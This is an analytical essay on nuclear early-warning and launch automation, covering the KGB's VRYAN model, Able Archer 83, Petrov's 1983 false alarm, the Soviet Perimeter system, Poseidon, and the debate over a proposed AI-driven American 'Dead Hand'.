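The Board did not publish a formula. In the simplest version of such a model, the program would multiply each element by its weight, add up the results for each country, and divide the Soviet total by the American one. The score would then fall when the United States grew stronger, even if nothing changed in the Soviet Union. If the American total rose by 11 per cent, a Soviet score of 50 would drop to 45.

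The score measured relative strength. KGB analysts treated it as a measure of danger only because they assumed that the United States might strike first once it had decisive superiority, an assumption the score could not be used to test. The 1984 figure may have described the balance of power fairly well. The Board thought that an accurate model would have shown the Soviet Union to be highly vulnerable. By its estimate, Soviet forces hit by a surprise attack could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their war plans required. But even an accurate measure of relative strength could not have shown whether the United States planned to attack.

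The Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, reportedly received assessments based on VRYAN once a month. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. According to one partly censored passage, the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks. However, the Board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the score, and the model was apparently not tied to any military plan. It is unclear how much the model influenced the leaders. Almost all of them had trained as engineers, and the Board suspected that the model appealed to them because it appeared to put numbers on a confusing situation.

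### How selective reports returned as a finding

In the spring of 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of KGB officers that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. VRYAN also became the name of a worldwide effort, better known as Operation RYAN, which assumed that these preparations were under way and collected signs of an attack.

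Andropov wanted the first instructions ready by November, and some officers abroad thought they were poor because they had been rushed. The list the Board published includes obvious military subjects, such as NATO's plans for nuclear strikes and the President's airborne command post. It also includes movements of money and gold on Wall Street, and of fine jewellery and rare paintings. Moscow later told its London station to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses.

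The officers in London searched for the items on the list. None of the political officers who worked on VRYAN there believed that an attack was close, and two told the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken, but they still reported what they found. From February 1983, stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had nothing new. A long run of empty reports might have corrected Moscow's view, because it would have been evidence that nothing was happening. But London often failed to send its report, and those it sent were highly selective.

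The reports also left out details that would have helped readers discount them. In March 1984 the station read in a British newspaper about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England, and reported it to Moscow in a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". KGB field reports customarily did not name specific sources, so a press story could look like secret intelligence. The same month, a junior officer sent an urgent message because he had heard a BBC report on cruise missiles. The station also passed on a story about a local blood drive, since blood drives were on the list. Headquarters praised that report as especially interesting, which could show officers what to send next.

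According to the Board, even harmless information from public sources entered the database. The Board described a self-reinforcing cycle in which the growing file seemed to confirm the leaders' fears and led Moscow to demand more reports. The material passed through several agencies and a computer before it reached the leaders, and by then there was little sign that it had come from a newspaper and been reported by an officer who did not believe in the threat.

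A list of this kind can produce alarm even in peacetime. Suppose it contains 100 signs, each with a one-in-ten chance of appearing in any peaceful fortnight. Officers who look for all of them will find about ten each fortnight. Those ten are evidence of war preparations only if more would appear before a war, and nobody can know that without counting the same signs in ordinary years. Hospitals need blood in peacetime too, so a blood drive should hardly change the estimate. Agreement among several services adds little. The Czechoslovak and East German services were also collecting for VRYAN, so any bias in Moscow's questions was a common-cause failure that affected all their reports.

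It is unclear how much these reports changed the score. The Board had no access to the individual data elements, some of which were economic statistics. A blood drive may have worried the people who read the cables without changing the score. The evidence that the cycle of reporting existed is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowered the score to 45.

By mid-1984, KGB officers felt that Moscow's instructions had become a ritual. When the acting head of the London station raised VRYAN with a senior colleague in Moscow in January 1985, the colleague answered with "a strong Russian expletive". The attack Moscow had expected for more than two years had not come, but VRYAN still ranked third among the KGB's collection priorities in 1989.

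### Able Archer and the dispute over the danger

From 7 to 11 November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. It closed a much larger series of manoeuvres that Soviet analysts knew as Autumn Forge 83, which included an airlift of 19,000 American troops to Europe, according to the National Security Archive. The 1983 exercise tested new release procedures and took NATO's forces, on paper, from normal readiness through several stages to general alert. In earlier years they had started at general alert.

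The Soviet response was unusually large. The Board reports that Soviet forces made more than 36 intelligence flights, moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them, and halted other flying from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Some forces went to 30 minutes' readiness around the clock. On 8 or 9 November, Moscow told KGB stations in Western Europe to look for signs of an impending nuclear attack. The alert apparently ended on 11 November.

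American analysts disagreed about what this meant. In May and August 1984, formal intelligence estimates concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and that their statements to the contrary were propaganda. The Board later called these judgments far too categorical. It thought that at least some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO attack, and that the United States might have placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It acknowledged the opposing evidence, above all that American intelligence had detected no large-scale mobilisation of the kind it expected before a Soviet attack, but questioned whether American intelligence would have noticed one.

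The Board's case that Soviet fear was genuine is stronger than its case about how close war came. Many of the Soviet steps were secret, which suggests they were not propaganda. But an alert can express fear without leading to an attack, and the Board said that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge. Its method also shared a weakness with VRYAN's. The Board accepted that some of the odd Soviet actions might have harmless explanations individually, but treated them together as a pattern. Unlike the KGB, though, it presented the result as one plausible interpretation and asked others to challenge it.

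VRYAN's contribution to the alert was probably indirect. Soviet military preparations began on 20 October, well before Moscow's telegram to its stations. Soviet war plans had long assumed that NATO would use a training exercise to hide the start of an attack, so the military had reason to worry about Able Archer without any computer. VRYAN helped determine what intelligence officers looked for, and its predictions of decline may have made the leaders more suspicious. But the report contains no evidence that the score set off the alert.

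The American officers in charge of the exercise did nothing when some Soviet forces moved to an unusual level of alert. The Board thought they were right, but that they had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance". It wanted future estimates to give each plausible explanation, its probability, and the damage that wrongly rejecting it would cause. Using this approach, an analyst in 1984 could have considered propaganda the most likely explanation and still recommended caution, because mistaking real fear for propaganda would have been the more dangerous error.

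### Reproducing Petrov's doubt

Petrov and the KGB officers in London both doubted the threat they had to report. Petrov's superiors needed to know whether the alarm was real, so his doubt was the most useful thing he could tell them. The London officers were told to report signs of war, and their reports had no obvious place for saying that the signs were meaningless. People took part at every stage of VRYAN, but this did little to correct it. Radars would have exposed the Oko error within half an hour, whereas only years without an attack could disprove the assumption behind VRYAN.

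Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, argue that Petrov used an understanding of context that automated systems often lack. Parts of his reasoning would be easy to program. A program might start from even odds that an alarm is real. If one real attack in fifty would begin with so few missiles, and half of all false alarms would look that small, the chance that the alarm is real falls to about 4 per cent. But the figure of one in fifty comes from a theory of American strategy, and there is no record of past nuclear attacks to check it against. A person would have to supply the figure and revise it as weapons and plans change.

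A machine would also need a way to detect when its own rating was unreliable. Oko's "highest" rating presumably meant that the signal closely resembled a missile plume, and it did not account for how little experience anyone had with the system. Machine learning would not automatically solve this, because engineers who believed that a grazing viewing angle had eliminated interference from sunlight might have left reflections out of the training simulations. Real recordings can help with false alarms, and by 2000 Russia had collected more than 15 years of data on natural phenomena, but such recordings cannot show what a real attack looks like.

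Petrov's third reason, the silent radars, depends on having a separate source of evidence and enough time to consult it. Depp and Scharre raise the idea of a "dual algorithm", two AI systems trained on different data that check each other. This could catch an error in one program, but if both received the same image from Cosmos 1382, sunlit clouds might mislead both. A second satellite viewing from another angle would help more, if it worked. Headlines in Russian strategic nuclear forces' *Blog archive* reported that Russia apparently had three early-warning satellites in March 2025, and in December described that part of the system as not in good shape. Data fusion, the combining of reports from several sensors, has the same limit as a dual algorithm, because fused reports are only as independent as their sources.

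The wording of an alert matters too. Depp and Scharre give the example of an algorithm that detects a missile being fuelled. If it reports "fueling", an analyst may look for more information, while "preparing to launch" is already a conclusion. The change from "launch" to "missile strike" on Petrov's screen similarly added interpretation, since the satellite had only detected bright spots. Petrov could at least explain to his superiors why he disagreed. *Nuclear weapons, AI and the June 1980 US false alarms* points out that people usually cannot trace how an AI system reached its assessment. A later officer might therefore find any uncertainty it reports as hard to check as its alarms.

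A machine that weighed the evidence as Petrov did, and put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, might have reported that probability instead of calling the alarm false. Petrov called it false because he thought that helping to start a war by mistake was worse than failing to confirm a real attack. The designers of an automated system would have to judge in advance how bad each error would be when they set the threshold for an alarm. If Podvig is right about Soviet policy, the Soviet Union did not plan to retaliate until the first warheads had exploded, so Petrov's choice was less risky than he could have known.

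## Perimeter, the Soviet semi-automatic retaliation system

If Soviet leaders waited for nuclear explosions before retaliating, the first explosions might kill them. By the mid-1980s Soviet engineers had built a system called Perimeter, nicknamed the Dead Hand, that could deliver a launch order to the missiles even if an attack had destroyed the Kremlin and the General Staff. West Hawaii Today (2012) calls it "partially automatic" and dates its first combat duty to 1985, so it played no part in the alarms of 1983.

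### Why an order might not arrive

Much of the first-hand evidence comes from *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), a doctoral thesis based on interviews with Soviet officers, officials and weapons designers. A. S. Kalashnikov, who had tested missiles and nuclear weapons, described communications as the Soviet Union's critical weakness. He reported that the United States had eight fully protected command centres and the Soviet Union had none, and that a single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East. He calculated that after an all-out attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2 per cent of its missiles. Two Soviet research institutes had estimated 6 and 10 per cent.

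Soviet officials also believed the United States might target them personally. James Schlesinger, a former American defence secretary, told Hines that Presidential Directive 59, the Carter administration's nuclear targeting policy, seemed to call for early strikes on Soviet leaders. Vitalii Kataev, who had worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, thought the American Pershing II missiles in Europe could only be meant for Soviet leaders, because most Soviet missiles were out of range.

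### From activation to launch

Perimeter was normally off. In an interview broadcast by KPBS (2009), the journalist Nicholas Thompson said that somebody in the defence ministry would have to turn it on in a crisis. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, links this step to the preliminary command that readied Soviet forces to retaliate. The political and military leaders would have agreed on that command in a secure conference call. The command connected the channels that could carry a launch order and allowed a reserve command post to give the order under certain conditions. In this account, the leaders would have approved a possible launch in advance, knowing that they might not survive to reconsider it.

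The system then looked for evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) lists sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure, and two of the officials Hines interviewed also mentioned light.

If the sensors indicated an explosion, the system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, if the link worked and 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, the machine would shut down, on the assumption that someone was still alive to order a counterattack. If the link was dead, launch authority passed immediately to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

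In the final step, command rockets carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads would send the launch order directly to individual silos as they flew. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces, told Hines that the rockets' own silos could withstand pressures of more than 3,400 pounds per square inch, over twice the minimum for ordinary Soviet silos. The United States had a similar radio package on a Minuteman missile, but somebody had to push a button to launch it.

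### Whether anyone had to push a button

The missiles could respond to the command rockets without any action by the officers at their silos, a point stressed by Bruce Blair, who described the system in print in 1993. Accounts differ on whether the command rockets themselves could launch without a human decision in the bunker.

Korobushin told Hines in December 1992 that light, radiation and pressure would together trigger the rockets without anyone needing to push a button. Four days later General Andrian Danilevich, who had directed the writing of the General Staff's main work on strategy, said that the military had considered a fully automatic response but rejected it because it could start a nuclear war by accident. In September 1993 the missile specialist Viktor Surikov said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger and that his superiors had approved it, but that Marshal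 Sergei Akhromeev then turned it down on Korobushin's advice.

If Surikov was right, Korobushin had told an American that a system he had helped to stop was working. He may have confused the rockets, which existed, with the nonexistent trigger. He also had a reason to exaggerate, since he mentioned the system to show that Directive 59 would have been futile. Danilevich wasn't entirely consistent either, having said earlier in the same interview that a massive strike would cause a rocket to launch and signal the automatic use of the remaining weapons.

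Soviet documents cited by Podvig make it less likely that the system was fully automatic. They record a 1980s proposal to activate an automatic mode in a "threatening period" and tell the adversary about it, making the system an automated threat. The leadership did not support the idea strongly enough, and the system never operated that way. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* also describes how designers considered full automation but settled on a system with duty officers in a bunker.

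Perimeter probably had a person in the loop, but nobody outside the system knows how much that person could decide. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man with a launch button, while Podvig refers to operators and says their degree of autonomy is unknown. An officer ordered to fire whenever the conditions were met would add little judgment. If the officer were allowed to assess the whole situation, he could refuse, as Petrov in effect did, but retaliation would be less certain.

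It is also unclear in what form Perimeter still exists. Thompson told ABC News in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that it remained in place at a lower level of alert, and Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that it was on combat duty. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) quotes Podvig calling it "just another cog in the machine". These statements support the view that Russia kept the system after the Cold War, but they do not show how it works today or how many missiles would respond.

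### The case for waiting

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who helped to perfect Perimeter, defended it as a way "to avoid a tragic mistake". If radar picks up something that could be an American attack or a flock of geese, leaders who expect to die within minutes may feel that they must fire immediately or lose the chance. Thompson explains that with Perimeter, they can turn the system on and wait. If nothing explodes, they turn it off, and if they are killed, the bunker crew can retaliate.

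A leader who launches on a false warning starts a nuclear war, while one who waits during a real attack may lose the ability to retaliate. If he considers these outcomes equally bad, he should launch once an attack seems more likely than not. If Perimeter makes waiting during a real attack only a tenth as bad as launching on a false warning, he should wait until he is about 91 per cent sure that the attack is real.

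Soviet officials had recognised this problem long before. Iurii Mozzhorin, the head of the main missile research institute, recalled asking at a meeting in 1966 whether anyone could really make such a decision in ten minutes, based on a report from a general looking at a radar screen. Surikov told Hines that knowledgeable Soviet leaders preferred to strike first because they did not trust their systems to survive an attack and respond. A dependable way to retaliate would have weakened that reason for striking first.

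There is less evidence that Perimeter changed what leaders would have done. It could give them a reason to wait, but they kept the means to launch quickly. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union already planned to absorb the first explosions and relied on hardened silos and large numbers of missiles as well as on Perimeter. Korobushin, however, said the missile forces had prepared to launch while American warheads were still in flight, once radar had confirmed the attack about 14 minutes before the first impact. An order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has also explicitly allowed nuclear use in response to reliable data about a missile launch, although Podvig thinks this may be meant to keep attackers uncertain.

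Buchanan and Imbrie conclude from this period, in *Hitting the Books*, that growing reliance on automation made an accidental launch more likely. Whether that applies to Perimeter depends on what could go wrong after someone had turned it on.

### False signals, dead lines and secrecy

Hines asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger Perimeter. Korobushin replied only that the system was off except in a crisis, which would not prevent a false trigger if an earthquake happened during one. Requiring several kinds of signal is a better safeguard, because an earthquake shakes the ground without producing a flash or radiation.

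An accidental nuclear explosion could produce all the signals that Perimeter was designed to detect. Podvig thinks that Soviet leaders might have assumed a single explosion was an accident and chosen not to retaliate. But an explosion in Moscow could kill those leaders and cut the link to the General Staff, so the loss of contact would not be independent evidence of an attack. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the chance of such an accident during a crisis is one in 1,000, and that the link is down for unrelated reasons one per cent of the time. If the two were independent, both would occur in one crisis in 100,000. If the explosion itself cuts the link half the time, both would occur in about one crisis in 2,000, which is roughly fifty times as often.

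Perimeter treated silence from the General Staff as a sign that the leaders were dead. On the weak network that Kalashnikov described, a broken cable could also cause silence while the leaders were alive and perhaps trying to end the war. In IEEE Spectrum's account, the waiting period applied only while the link worked, and if the link failed, authority passed to the bunker at once, with no time allowed for repairs.

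Because Perimeter was secret, it couldn't discourage an enemy from trying to kill Soviet leaders. George Shultz, the American secretary of state when it entered service, had not heard of it. Thompson gave KPBS three reasons for the secrecy: the Soviet Union was so secretive that it did not even tell its own arms negotiators, the Americans might have disabled or tricked a system they knew about, and the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders, who already knew about it. Disclosing the system might not have persuaded Washington, which greeted the 1982 Soviet pledge of no first use of nuclear weapons with considerable scepticism.

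Stopping a launch would have become harder at each step. Living leaders who could still reach the bunker could call it off. After contact had failed, only the crew could prevent the launch, and after the command rockets had sent their orders, nobody could recall the missiles. Podvig writes that the threshold for the first step, the preliminary command, was not especially high, because the command did not launch anything. Leaders could therefore respond to an uncertain warning without firing, but they might also give the reserve post conditional launch authority during a false alarm. Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, but that standard did not cover a mistaken launch by the reserve post, which would have been authorised.

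### Less confidence, more automation

The Soviet fear of losing the ability to retaliate fits Horowitz's argument about confidence in a second strike. Automation may give a nuclear-armed state faster reactions or weapons that can stay on patrol longer, but with some loss of reliability. A state that already trusts its second strike gains little from this trade and can keep older, slower procedures, while one that expects to lose its leaders or weapons in the first attack has more to gain and may accept a system it would otherwise consider too dangerous. Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be tempted. A similar worry about lost time motivated a 2019 proposal for an American Dead Hand.

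Perimeter only partly supports the argument. Soviet experts doubted that their forces could retaliate, and the Soviet Union automated much of the process. Yet it apparently refused to automate the final decision, even though a bunker crew might hesitate and a machine would not. Danilevich attributed this refusal to fear of accidental war. Horowitz likewise expects militaries to be wary of giving up control, since they want their weapons to work and to fire only on command.

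He also has to distinguish between two kinds of automation, either of which an insecure state might want. A system that preserves the ability to deliver a launch order after an attack can reduce the pressure to fire early, while one that launches on a sensor warning leaves people no time to discover a mistake.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Better surveillance could create the insecurity that Horowitz describes. Many second-strike weapons survive because an enemy doesn't know where they are. Drones could watch for the trucks that carry and launch mobile missiles, and algorithms could combine their images with other intelligence quickly enough to follow the trucks almost in real time. A navy could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and use machine learning to decide where to search. Task Force Ocean, an American research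 effort, set out to collect ocean data and train programs to track targets better than people can.

To disarm an enemy, however, an attacker must know where nearly all of the enemy's launchers are at the same moment, pass the positions to its own weapons and hit the launchers before they move. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres during the half-hour flight of an ICBM. In a crisis the defender would also hide its launchers as well as it could.

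If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, about five would survive on average. A 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100 would require a success rate of about 99.9 per cent against each one. Podvig cites a Soviet document that assumed only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. At the same ratio, 5 per cent could destroy about 27.

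An underwater drone that follows a submarine has to stay quiet and run for a long time on limited power. Radio waves travel poorly through seawater, so the drone cannot easily report what it finds. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known narrow waters, but tracking even them would require so many sensors that Horowitz thinks batteries and miniature electronics would have to improve along with AI. He adds that the danger would grow if all these technologies advanced faster than most experts expect.

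These obstacles make a successful disarming strike unlikely, but they may not reassure a state that fears one, because it cannot inspect its rival's tracking system and has good reason to plan for the worst. It could therefore automate its response to a capability its rival does not have.

### Poseidon

In Russia's Poseidon, formerly called Status-6, the weapon itself is automated. President Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018 as an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry "massive nuclear ordnance". Horowitz considers it more a torpedo than a vessel. In theory it could wait for years near the American coast and give Russia a fast and reliable way to attack.

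In October 2025 Putin said that a submarine had launched a Poseidon in a test and that the weapon's nuclear power unit had run for a time. This is the developer's claim, and even a successful test would not mean that the weapon had been deployed. In 2026 Horowitz still described a controversy over whether the system exists and how close it is to service.

Uncrewed weapons could in principle strengthen a second strike. A vehicle with no crew to feed or relieve could remain at sea much longer than a crewed submarine, which might help a country with few nuclear weapons. Horowitz doubts that most countries would accept the loss of control, but he considers Russia a major exception. He suggests that Russia sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's and may therefore depend on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. The United States considered an uncrewed option for its B-21 bomber and decided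 against it. General Robin Rand, who led the Air Force's nuclear command, said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop", especially for nuclear missions.

An underwater weapon such as Poseidon is hard to control because seawater interferes with communications. If a Poseidon waiting near a coast could attack only on a fresh order, a communications failure might make it useless. If its software let it attack after losing contact, the loss of contact would serve as authorization, much as it did in Perimeter, but without officers in a bunker to question the decision. The same failure could block an order to stand down. A bomber crew that receives a doubtful order can ask for confirmation or turn back, whereas Poseidon's designers would have to decide before the weapon left port which signals should make it stop.

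## The 2019 proposal for an American automatic response and the Bulletin debate

Soviet leaders apparently refused to let a machine make the final decision, even in a system designed to work after their deaths. In August 2019, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), who had designed and taught NC3 courses for the US Air Force, suggested in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States might have to go further. They proposed an AI-based system that "detects, decides, and directs", choosing among responses that the president had approved beforehand. Their article, in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, drew mostly critical replies. One of the first appeared two weeks later in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about man-made threats to humanity. The Bulletin had covered AI and nuclear stability the year before and has returned to the subject several times since.

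### The argument from lost time

Lowther and McGiffin began by noting that warning time had shrunk since the 1950s. They expected three kinds of new Russian and Chinese weapons to shrink it further. A hypersonic cruise missile flies under power at about five times the speed of sound, and a RAND engineer they quoted said it might leave six minutes between launch and impact. Other cruise missiles are slower but hard to detect, because they fly low, follow the terrain and can approach from several directions at once. A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched on a ballistic missile and then glides through the atmosphere at up to 20 times the speed of sound. It turns in flight, so its target may stay unclear until the last seconds.

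The next premise is that a president might be unable to respond. He would have to understand the attack, choose a response and send the order before the first weapons arrived, and those weapons might strike the command network. After such a strike, only the part of the network built to survive an attack, which planners call the "thin line", would still carry orders.

The last premise is that deterrence depends on what an adversary believes. If leaders in Moscow or Beijing thought a surprise attack could prevent the order to retaliate, American weapons would deter them less, however many survived.

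Lowther and McGiffin concluded that the president might have to decide in advance how the United States would respond to each kind of attack. The machine would then detect the attack, select the matching response and send the order. In a follow-up that October, *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) called this a shift from "detect-decide-direct" to "decide-detect-direct".

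The title's comparison with the Soviet Dead Hand is misleading. That system, Perimeter, checked for nuclear explosions and a loss of communication with the General Staff. The proposed American system would act on its own assessment of weapons still in flight, so it would launch on warning without a human decision.

### Three other ways out

Lowther and McGiffin proposed the AI system as the last of four options. The first was a sturdier second strike, with ICBMs that move by road and rail instead of sitting in silos. This would mean absorbing a first strike and redirecting a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. The second was to attack first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike. The third was to cut the enemy's warning time as well, by placing missiles near its borders until it agreed to negotiate. They believed this was how the 1987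 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had come about, but admitted that it would fail if one power, such as China, stayed out of the talks.

Peter W. Singer of the New America Foundation found the second option more alarming than the AI. He told Motherboard, a technology news site, that this option would lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons. Striking first on a mistaken forecast would also be harder to excuse than launching on a mistaken detection, because the enemy would not appear to have fired anything.

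The 2019 article is more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin called AI "no panacea" and thought it might relieve the time pressure only slightly. They pointed out that the best Go-playing program had learned by playing repeatedly, which is impossible with nuclear war. Their main concern, they wrote, was that neither the official modernisation plan nor its critics dealt seriously with shrinking decision time. Lowther later said they had chosen the title to attract readers, and complained that opponents had attacked a straw man. He also thought critics were applying a double standard by expecting perfection from a machine when people err from stress, bias and groupthink. He argued that nuclear safety had come from layers of checks and that AI would need them too.

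### Manual and automatic modes

About five years later, the pair supplied the design missing from their first article in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. Soon after an election, the new president would work through a range of possible first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. Staff would enter these choices into the system. In manual mode, the software would process warning data faster and, during a real attack, show the president the pre-selected response that best fitted it. In automatic mode, it would select the closest match and authorise the response itself. A president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary that he had done so.

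Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would decide in advance how the United States would respond to a given attack, but in automatic mode the machine would judge whether that attack had occurred. Their claim that the system avoids giving decision-making authority to AI, because the president has already decided, is therefore only half right. In the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 and the Soviet alarm of 1983, the error was about whether an attack was happening, not how to respond to one.

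Matching an attack to the closest scenario is also a problem because some scenario will always be the closest, even if none fits. If the president's list covered large attacks on silos and cities, and five missiles appeared, the software would need a rule for determining that nothing on the list fitted, and Lowther and McGiffin don't give one.

They do propose a safeguard against false detections. Several algorithms of different design would perform each task, and the result would go forward only if all of them agreed. Otherwise, a person would step in. Suppose each of three algorithms mistakes one bright reflection in 100 for a missile. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about only one reflection in a million. But if each also recognises 95 per cent of real launches, all three will recognise only about 86 per cent of them. The other 14 per cent would go to a person,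 who would have no more time than the president has now. And if the algorithms read the same sensor, their errors would not be fully independent.

The manual mode is easier to defend. Lowther and McGiffin observe that presidents don't take part in nuclear exercises and would face the decision for the first time during a real attack. Thinking through the options in peacetime would help prepare them, and it requires no AI.

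### What a second strike leaves to speed

*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) was the Bulletin's first reply and drew mainly on an interview with Horowitz. Two of its objections concern the machine's reliability. The first is that, because of automation bias, an officer kept in the system might defer to the machine. Horowitz worried that "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment", or that there would be no Petrov. The second is that engineers would have to train a warning algorithm entirely on simulated attacks.

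His third objection would apply even to a reliable machine. Horowitz told Field that the United States was unlikely to build such a system, because its secure second-strike capability let it tolerate some loss of warning time.

Field counters this with Lowther and McGiffin's point that a second strike means there has already been a first. In their article, they list the possible results of a first strike as many American deaths, the loss of the country's leaders, and damage to its weapons and command network. Nobody disputes this, but launching American missiles automatically would not stop warheads already on their way. An automatic system would save American lives only if it deterred the attack or if the American missiles destroyed enemy weapons that had not yet been fired.

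The answer therefore depends on how much an automatic response would add to deterrence. It would add little if an attacker already expects submarines to destroy his country within a day, even if a machine could do it within minutes. It would help only if he believes he can prevent any order from reaching the surviving weapons. The dispute is therefore mainly about the command links. Lowther and McGiffin left America's ballistic-missile submarines out of their 2019 argument, which made the problem seem to be launching quickly, when it may be getting a message through.

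### Whether the warning is getting shorter

The premise about time also has weak spots. In *Whither Skynet?*, a reply published the following month, O'Brien (2019), a War on the Rocks editor and weapons analyst, argued that the new Russian weapons had not changed the strategic balance much. Over a long distance, a glide vehicle takes longer to arrive than an ordinary ICBM. The president might not know where the vehicles would land, but would probably know how many were coming. Submarines carrying cruise missiles had been able to threaten Washington for decades, and the government had responded by spreading leaders over several fixed and mobile sites. Poseidon, the nuclear torpedo, could not reach the headquarters of American nuclear forces in inland Nebraska.

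On glide vehicles, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) seems to contradict O'Brien. It agrees that they are not much faster than ICBMs, but says they can get much closer before anyone detects them, which cuts the time for a decision to less than ten minutes. Both accounts can be right, because they measure warning time from different moments. Satellites should detect the booster at launch, as with any ICBM, but ground radars could give far less warning than the roughly 15 minutes they gave for an ICBM in 1983. For example, a vehicle gliding at a height of 50 kilometres would rise above the horizon of a radar near its target when it was only about 800 kilometres away. At 20 times the speed of sound, it would cover that distance in little over two minutes. Radars further forward would detect it sooner.

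On this reading, the new weapons mainly reduce the time for confirmation. That weakens the case for an automatic launch, because the machine would have no more time for confirmation than the president. It could launch on the satellite report alone, which is the kind of evidence that misled the Soviet system in 1983, or it could wait for radar and lose most of the minutes it was supposed to save. Lowther and McGiffin say that two kinds of sensor should keep confirming each other. A system that followed this rule would probably have rejected the 1983 alarm, but it would not be much faster than the present one.

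Stealthy cruise missiles present a different problem because, as O'Brien notes, their launch plumes are small and they can approach by routes that air defence radars cover poorly. If the sensors miss such a missile, faster software will have no data to process until the missile explodes.

The six-minute figure holds up better against these objections. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers about 550 kilometres in six minutes, so one launched from a ship, submarine or aircraft that close to Washington could leave the president no useful time. In 2019 Lowther and McGiffin described these weapons as still in development. But submarine-launched ballistic missiles already left very little time, and American planners had dealt with that mostly by making sure somebody could still give orders after a strike.

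### Protecting the order instead

O'Brien wanted to expand existing measures: mobile command posts, duplicate communications, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air to stay up longer. He considered them affordable and well understood, and none of them can start a war because of a software error.

He also suggested letters of last resort, a British practice. Each new prime minister writes to the captains of the country's missile submarines, telling them what to do if nuclear war has destroyed the United Kingdom. The prime minister decides in advance, as the president would under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. But a captain, instead of an algorithm, judges whether the condition has been met, and he does so after the attack, under no pressure to fire within minutes. The captains have orders even if the leader is dead, and nobody has to trust a warning. Waiting leaves silos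 and bombers exposed, so the practice suits a country that relies on submarines.

Even assuming the balance had shifted, O'Brien doubted that a machine could cope with the information available in a crisis. Both players can see every stone on a Go board, but in a war the enemy would feed false data to the sensors and attack the satellites and cables that carry the true data. O'Brien did want automation for sorting intelligence. In 1962 American analysts had photographs of the Soviet freighter *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a suspected warhead storage base and later unloading in Cuba. They connected the two only in January 1963, after Washington had planned to bomb and invade the island without knowing that warheads had arrived. Software that made the connection in time would have given leaders a reason for caution.

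A commentary from CSIS, a Washington research institute, also said that Lowther and McGiffin might be right about the time problem but that their solution was wrong. It added that the director of the Pentagon's AI centre had voiced doubts too.

### The Bulletin's wider case

Horowitz's main objection holds only while second-strike forces stay secure. Lohn and Geist (2018) had already raised concerns about that in the Bulletin article *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, arguing that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling any weapons. As sensors multiply and software gets better at combining their data, governments may fear that the missiles and submarines they rely on for retaliation are vulnerable. Motherboard quoted the RAND report behind the article as saying that AI "needs only to be perceived as highly effective" to be destabilising.

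Fear of a disarming strike could push a government towards the kind of automation that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, even if such a strike remains out of reach. Lohn and Geist also considered machines that advise leaders in a crisis. They thought reliable ones were far off and noted that an opponent could easily fool an AI system, for example by repainting a vehicle before it is photographed.

Kallenborn (2022), in *Giving an AI control of nuclear weapons*, addressed launch authority directly, again using Petrov as the example. He wrote that if Petrov had been a machine programmed to respond whenever confidence was high enough, the error would have started a nuclear war. This overstates Petrov's historical power, since there were levels of command above him, but it works well as an objection to automatic mode, which removes those levels. Requiring high confidence would not have stopped the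 1983 alarm, because the computer gave it the top rating.

In 2023 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists extended its criticism from launch decisions to the whole command system with *'Artificial Escalation'*, an article accompanying a short film made for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. In the film, set in 2032, the United States and China have put AI throughout their nuclear command systems to give commanders better information and more time, and a crisis gets out of control. The article quotes the 2019 proposal and objects to any use of AI in the critical functions of NC3. It cites the lack of real data, people's deference to machines, cyberattacks that could spread through a network, and false information that could drown out reliable contact between rivals.

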